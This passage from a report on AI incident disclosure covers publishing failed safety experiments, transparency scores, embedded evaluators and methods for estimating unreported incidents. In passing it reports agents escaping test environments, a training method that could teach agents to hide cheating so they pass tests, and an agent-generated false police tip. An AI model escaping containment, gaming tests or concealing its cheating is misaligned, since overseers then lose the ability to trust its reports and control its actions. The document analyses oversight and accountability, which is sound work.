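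METR and Redwood Research checked the breach differently, by examining the agents' records. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Such investigations complement experiments, because researchers can use records to learn what happened in one case and test by experiment whether a suspected cause produces the same behaviour elsewhere.

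Failed experiments could be just as useful to publish. Suppose ten developers each plan to spend two months on the same idea for stopping agents from cheating, and the idea doesn't work. If the first to try it publishes the failure, the other nine save 18 months of work between them. Publishing is even more useful if the idea only appears to work, for example because it teaches agents to hide their cheating so that they pass the tests. A developer that didn't know this might release a model that still cheats.

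Companies have little reason to write up such failures. Write-ups take staff time and help rivals, and Bostrom notes that researchers publish partly to show off their skill, which a failed experiment rarely does. A short notice that something "did not work" can also mislead, since the team may have made a mistake and others may then abandon a good idea. Readers need enough detail to judge how well the team tested the idea. It is hard to measure how much work such accounts save, because nobody records the experiments that teams decide not to run.

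### Whether a finding helps attackers or defenders more

Bostrom was mostly concerned with developers who build unsafe AI in a hurry. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, considered people who misuse AI deliberately. They asked whether a published finding would help those people more than it would help anyone trying to stop them.

Their question arose from a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, to show that withholding it was futile. Many critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish the flaws they find.

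Shevlane and Dafoe explain why those arguments may not apply to AI. The table contrasts a software flaw with one of their examples, in which criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone.

| Question | Software flaw | Faked voice |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers have found the method themselves? | Often, because there are so many flaws to find | Many could copy a published method, but few could invent it |
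| Is there a complete fix? | Usually, and often within weeks | Not an easy one, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Often, through automatic updates | Only if people change their habits or somebody monitors their calls |

Software that detects fakes would help, but attackers who have it can use it to discard the fakes it catches and publish only the rest. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news for study, tested this kind of filtering. After they removed every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

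The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves. A paper that describes a new idea mainly helps experts, whereas working code also helps people who couldn't have written it. A developer can therefore publish an idea and hold back the code, though other researchers may soon write their own.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense because if everyone relied on it, everyone would publish. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do. That is a reasonable way to set a norm, but one researcher who holds back while the rest publish may achieve very little.

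In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of research, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of AI companies, so research that makes misuse worse on balance could still be worth publishing.

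The test favours publication more when the harm is accidental. A developer whose agents escape from tests can seal the test environment and retrain the model, whereas nobody can train the public to stop trusting voices. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point in an appendix on unintended harm, where they describe fixing the technology itself as a key remedy. Most of the failures disclosed in 2026 were of this kind, and developers can use the lessons more readily than criminals can.

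### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators covering what goes into a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release.

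Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately, agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases and discussed the rest. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
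|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall of 17 points exaggerates how much companies changed. In 2025 the researchers replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that only 30 per cent of the companies it approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

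Companies disclosed least about how they build their models. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 points for training data, computing power and methods, compared with 13.8 of 30 for the model itself and 17.8 of 36 for what happens after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points, although Bostrom had described openness as part of OpenAI's brand in 2017.

Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee a high score either. Among the companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM isn't competing to build the most capable models, so it probably has less to lose by disclosing.

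Most companies published results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but they often left out the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far to trust the results.

The leading companies already do part of what Bostrom's argument recommends, by keeping their methods secret and publishing some safety results. But they also withhold much of what outsiders would need to check those results, and Bostrom expected such outside checking to be the main benefit of openness. The index does not cover the post-mortems of 2026, because it assessed models current in May 2025. It also measures disclosure about a company's main model, so a company could publish many good safety papers and still score badly.

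### Publishing safety research but not capability research

The computer scientist Viktoriya Krakovna asked in *Clopen AI* (2016) which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. A company could publish its safety research in full, including the tests, and keep private the methods that make its models more capable. This policy only works if people can tell the two kinds of research apart.

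Safety research often can't be published without also revealing how to make AI more capable or more dangerous. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product. Anthropic's experiment shows developers what to avoid, but a full set of its training tasks would also show how to make a model more likely to attack outsiders. Bostrom suggests that the method for controlling an advanced AI might depend on how that AI works, so explaining the method could require revealing the AI's design.

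Still, some research findings help rivals more than others. A rival learns almost nothing about building a better model from the advice to check that a test environment is sealed. It learns a little more from a test for dangerous behaviour, and may learn a great deal from a new training method. The objection is therefore strong against publishing training methods but weak against publishing most procedural failures, including those that led to the Hugging Face breach.

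When publishing research has both benefits and risks, a company can publish part of it. Anthropic could publish the finding that rewarding cheating makes break-outs more likely, but share the training tasks only with researchers who want to repeat the experiment. Fewer people could then check the result, but a group that can repeat an experiment properly is more useful than a large audience that has to trust the result.

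### Evaluators inside the company

A company can let outsiders read its methods without publishing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. METR can examine more of that material and publish its conclusions.

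According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the model. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

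Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has the highest level, which gives evaluators the most freedom.

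Evaluators also have difficulty separating safety from capability. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions. If METR concluded that a particular training method had caused a break-out, Anthropic might most want to remove the method's name, which might also be the most useful part of the report.

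| Arrangement | Who can check a safety claim | What rivals learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish methods and safety research | Anyone with the skill and computing power | Nearly everything | The leader may lose its margin |
| Publish safety research only | The same people, for whatever the company includes | The safety work, and what it reveals about methods | The two kinds of research overlap |
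| Admit evaluators | Only the evaluators | What the evaluators may publish | Everyone else has to trust them |

That trust depends partly on who pays the evaluators and who chooses them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

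The access is also voluntary, so a company can offer less than it promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

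METR now works with both companies, so it could notice if both made the same mistake. But other developers would benefit only if METR could publish enough detail for them to recognise the mistake in their own systems.

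## How to tell whether a reporting system works

An evaluator who can read a developer's records could check whether its staff report what goes wrong. Most outsiders see only the number of reports, which is a poor measure of how well the system works. The number may rise because there are more failures or because staff are more open about them. Edmondson, for example, found that better-run hospital units recorded more errors.

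A fall in reports is just as ambiguous as a rise. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) describes a US Air Force programme in which reports were on course to drop from 688 in one fiscal year to 543 in the next, and treats this as a worry. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, however, welcomed a fall in its own reports.

A count of AI failures also depends on how much people use the systems, as Mengesha and colleagues point out:

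reports = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose a developer's agents complete 1 million tasks in spring and 2 million in autumn, while staff reports of failures rise from 50 to 150. Reports per million tasks have then risen from 50 to 75. The agents may have got worse, or staff may have become more candid. To find out, an auditor could read a random sample of transcripts from each season. If failures are equally common in both samples, greater candour is the more likely explanation.

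Rankings of companies by number of incidents have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any listed American company except Alphabet. Both have vast numbers of users and many journalists watching them, so the higher counts don't show that their systems fail more often.

Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. Human editors had grouped the 3,805 AI Incident Database reports used in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) into 815 incidents. If one model makes the same mistake in a hundred hospitals, that could be one incident or a hundred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists this as an unsettled question.

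### Five better measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of near misses | Near misses divided by all reported events | It also rises when staff stop reporting harm |
| Delay | Days from the event to its detection, and from detection to telling the people affected | It leaves out failures that nobody has detected yet |
| Verified changes | Reports that led to a change somebody else has checked, divided by all reports | Trivial changes count as much as important ones |
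| Repeat failures | Failures with a cause the company had promised to fix, divided by all failures | A company can describe every repeat as something new |
| Found first by outsiders | Incidents that outsiders noticed first, divided by all known incidents | It stays low if outsiders have no way to look |

A high share of near misses among reports suggests that people speak up before anyone gets hurt. But the share also rises when staff hide harmful events. If they report 90 near misses and 10 harmful events one year, then report 90 near misses again but hide half of the 10 harmful events the next, the share rises from 90 to about 95 per cent. The people who run a system should therefore publish both counts as well as the share.

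Reporting delays make recent months look better than they were, because databases often record an AI incident days or months after it happened. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a correction from epidemiology, which estimates the usual delay and predicts how many recent incidents have yet to appear. Without such a correction, a company that searches its old records and finds a failure from January will increase its average delay, even though it was right to search.

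The dates need definitions. The European Commission's form for serious incidents includes the dates when an incident started, ended and was detected. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end" could be the day the company fixed its system or the day the harm stopped.

A reply to a report is weaker evidence that the system works than a change is. Each year from 1999 to 2006, between 24 and 36 per cent of NASA's aviation alerts and notices drew a response. Those figures don't show how many problems were fixed, because recipients may have fixed a problem without replying or replied without fixing it. A company should count a change only after someone who wasn't responsible for it has tested it.

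An organisation can test a repair by deliberately causing the failure again. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends planting controlled faults in realistic work to find out whether an organisation detects them, passes the warning on and recovers. The same method could measure how candidly staff report faults. If a company plants 20 harmless faults and staff report 14, the reporting rate is 70 per cent, which cannot be worked out from ordinary reports alone. Staff should know that such tests happen, and nobody should record who missed a fault, or staff will feel that the tests are meant to trap them.

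Whether a failure counts as a repeat depends on how broadly the company describes its cause. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in May, and another model did so in September. The second escape is a repeat if the cause of the first is described as "agents can escape", but it might not be if the cause is described as a particular flaw in one program. The company should write down the cause when it promises the repair, before it knows which description will make it look better.

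Monitoring software misses many failures, so it matters who notices them. In 19 of the 36 public incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), no alert went off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The sample is small and favours incidents with documented harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of commercial generative AI services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Some of those people may have worked for the companies, so neither figure is the share that outsiders found first.

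### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

All five measures leave out incidents that are on nobody's list. With two independent lists, researchers can estimate the number of missing incidents from how much the lists overlap. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose a company logs 40 incidents, outsiders find 25, and 10 are on both lists. The company has logged 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40 per cent. If it logs the same share of all incidents, its 40 are 40 per cent of the total, so the total is

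40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists contain 55 different incidents between them, which leaves about 45 on neither.

Inspectors have used the first half of this method on American hospitals. The health department's inspector general found cases of harm among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals had missed 49 per cent of 266 cases. Another 16 per cent were unclear, so the hospitals had recorded between 35 and 51 per cent. According to TechTarget, the inspector general had put the share missed at 86 per cent in 2012. If the two studies are comparable, hospitals became much better at recording harm, which a count of their reports could not have shown.

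The estimate of 100 assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more and no less likely to be on the other. For AI this is doubtful, because a dramatic failure attracts everyone's attention. The same 40, 25 and 10 could come from 200 incidents:

| | Actual incidents | Company logs | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
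| Quiet | 180 | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

When the same incidents tend to reach both lists, the estimate is too low. Most of the incidents on both lists are conspicuous ones, which makes the company look better at noticing failures than it is. The formula still gives 100, half the true number.

Estimating each group separately corrects this, since 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 and 24 × 15 / 2 = 180. But the second estimate is based on two matches. With one match it would be 360, and with three it would be 120.

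The estimate is too high when being on one list makes an incident less likely to be on the other. This could happen if journalists look for failures that companies have kept quiet about, or if a company mostly logs test failures that outsiders can't see. Poor matching also raises the estimate, which doubles to 200 if an analyst doesn't recognise five of the ten shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that used the method on drug side effects, adds that both lists must use the same definition and cover the same place and period. Even if all these conditions are met, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60 to 130 with numbers this small.

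Larger lists reduce the role of chance. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared 70,063 injuries in an official register with 44,075 in an insurer's records, and found 31,189 in both. The formula gives a total of about 99,000, with about 16 per cent on neither list. In separate estimates by severity, the two lists together missed about 18 per cent of injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care, but only 3 per cent of those that put someone in hospital. People with insecure jobs were about 50 per cent more likely to have an injury go unreported, which fits the idea that fear stops people from reporting.

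### Macrae's criticism of hospital reporting

Carl Macrae, a psychologist who studies safety, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) that health services had copied aviation's forms and databases but not its habit of investigating. He wrote that "we collect too much and do too little", and better statistics would not have satisfied him.

Macrae contrasted two images from aviation. In the first, somebody finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, and the whole industry then replaces wires like it. The second is the 47 filing cabinets in which British Airways kept its past investigations in 1989, most of them of only historical interest. He thought hospitals had built up a similar archive. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the national system in England and Wales were falls, and another report of a common kind of fall taught people little. Macrae wrote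 that if staff keep reporting the same event, they are good at reporting but their organisation is bad at learning.

Macrae wanted several changes:

- Hospitals should name the specific events they most want to hear about, update that list as risks change, and keep a category for anything else.
- Reports should be short, because early accounts are often wrong. The detail should come from an investigation.
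- An independent safety team that answers to the board should receive reports, so that line managers can't filter them or use them to punish people.
- Staff should help to investigate and repair what they report.
- Managers should have to account for the improvements they make, not for the number of failures.

A national body should investigate the most serious cases, as accident investigators do in aviation.

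The inspector general's later findings support him. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they recorded, and made improvements after even fewer. Legal duties to report didn't help much. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* says that hospitals passed on five of the 15 recorded events they had to report to federal or state authorities.

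An example from banking supports his point about keeping a category for anything else. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, describe an American rule that made banks report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals found ways around it, so the government added a more flexible report for anything suspicious. The flexible reports are harder to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime.

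Some researchers still see value in large collections of incident reports. *Opportunities for incident reporting* is a reply to Macrae from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 reports from family doctors and other primary care providers. They agreed that more reports should not be the aim, but saw a chance to seek reports from particular professions. The two positions are compatible if someone has time to act on the findings. AI companies may soon face a worse version of the problem Macrae described, since automated monitors can produce alerts far faster than nurses can fill in forms.

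### Which measures work for AI in 2026

Outsiders can roughly estimate who finds AI failures first. It is publicly known who noticed eight of the best-documented events of 2026. Four outside groups (Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute, Transluce and Epoch AI) noticed one each, and Anthropic found the other four. Half is a high share for outsiders, but eight famous cases are not a fair sample, and Transluce wasn't sure whose agents it had seen. A company that appears to be the last to find a failure may also have known about it before anyone else, as OpenAI did with its agents' posts on the German wiki.

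The delays in some cases are public, such as the 72 days Anthropic took to detect the false police tip. But few accounts give all three dates, so nobody can calculate a company's typical delay or compare companies.

The share of near misses is unknown, because no frontier developer publishes a total. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed changes they made after their failures, but the evidence for those changes comes mainly from the companies themselves. METR now has access to both companies and may be able to check the changes.

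Repeat failures can be seen individually, but calculating their rate requires a count of how often agents ran. Anthropic's July search included that count, which gives a rate of about one real break-in per 23,500 test runs. To show whether break-ins are becoming rarer, Anthropic would have to publish the same figure for later tests, and other developers would have to count in the same way.

The two-list estimate isn't possible yet either. Companies keep their full logs private, and reports to regulators in the EU, California and New York need not become public. Comparing two public databases doesn't help, because both draw on the same news stories. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that one public catalogue, AIAAIC, had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. This copying makes the estimated total too low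 by inflating the overlap. The two catalogues also share only six data fields, so some matches could be missed, which would make the estimate too high. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases lack the activity logs and system details that would help show whether two accounts describe the same event.

An evaluator inside a company could avoid most of this problem. It could compare the company's private log with a list that outsiders had compiled without the company's help, then publish only the length of each list and the number of matches, which would reveal no secrets. Until somebody does this, the total remains unknown. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

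### A checklist for outsiders

For a proposed system:

- Can an engineer tell within a minute whether she has to report an event, and is there somewhere to report one that fits no category?
- Who will read the reports, can they punish the sender, and what have they promised in writing?
- Does the budget pay for people to investigate, or only for a form and a database?
- Who has to act on the findings, and who checks that they did?

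For a running system:

- Which changes can it point to that began with a report, and has anyone independent tested them?
- Does it publish near misses and harmful events separately, along with how much people used the AI?
- Does it give the dates of the event, its detection and the notice to those affected, for old failures as well as new ones?
- Which failures came back after a promised repair?
- How many did outsiders find first, and has anyone compared their list with the company's own?
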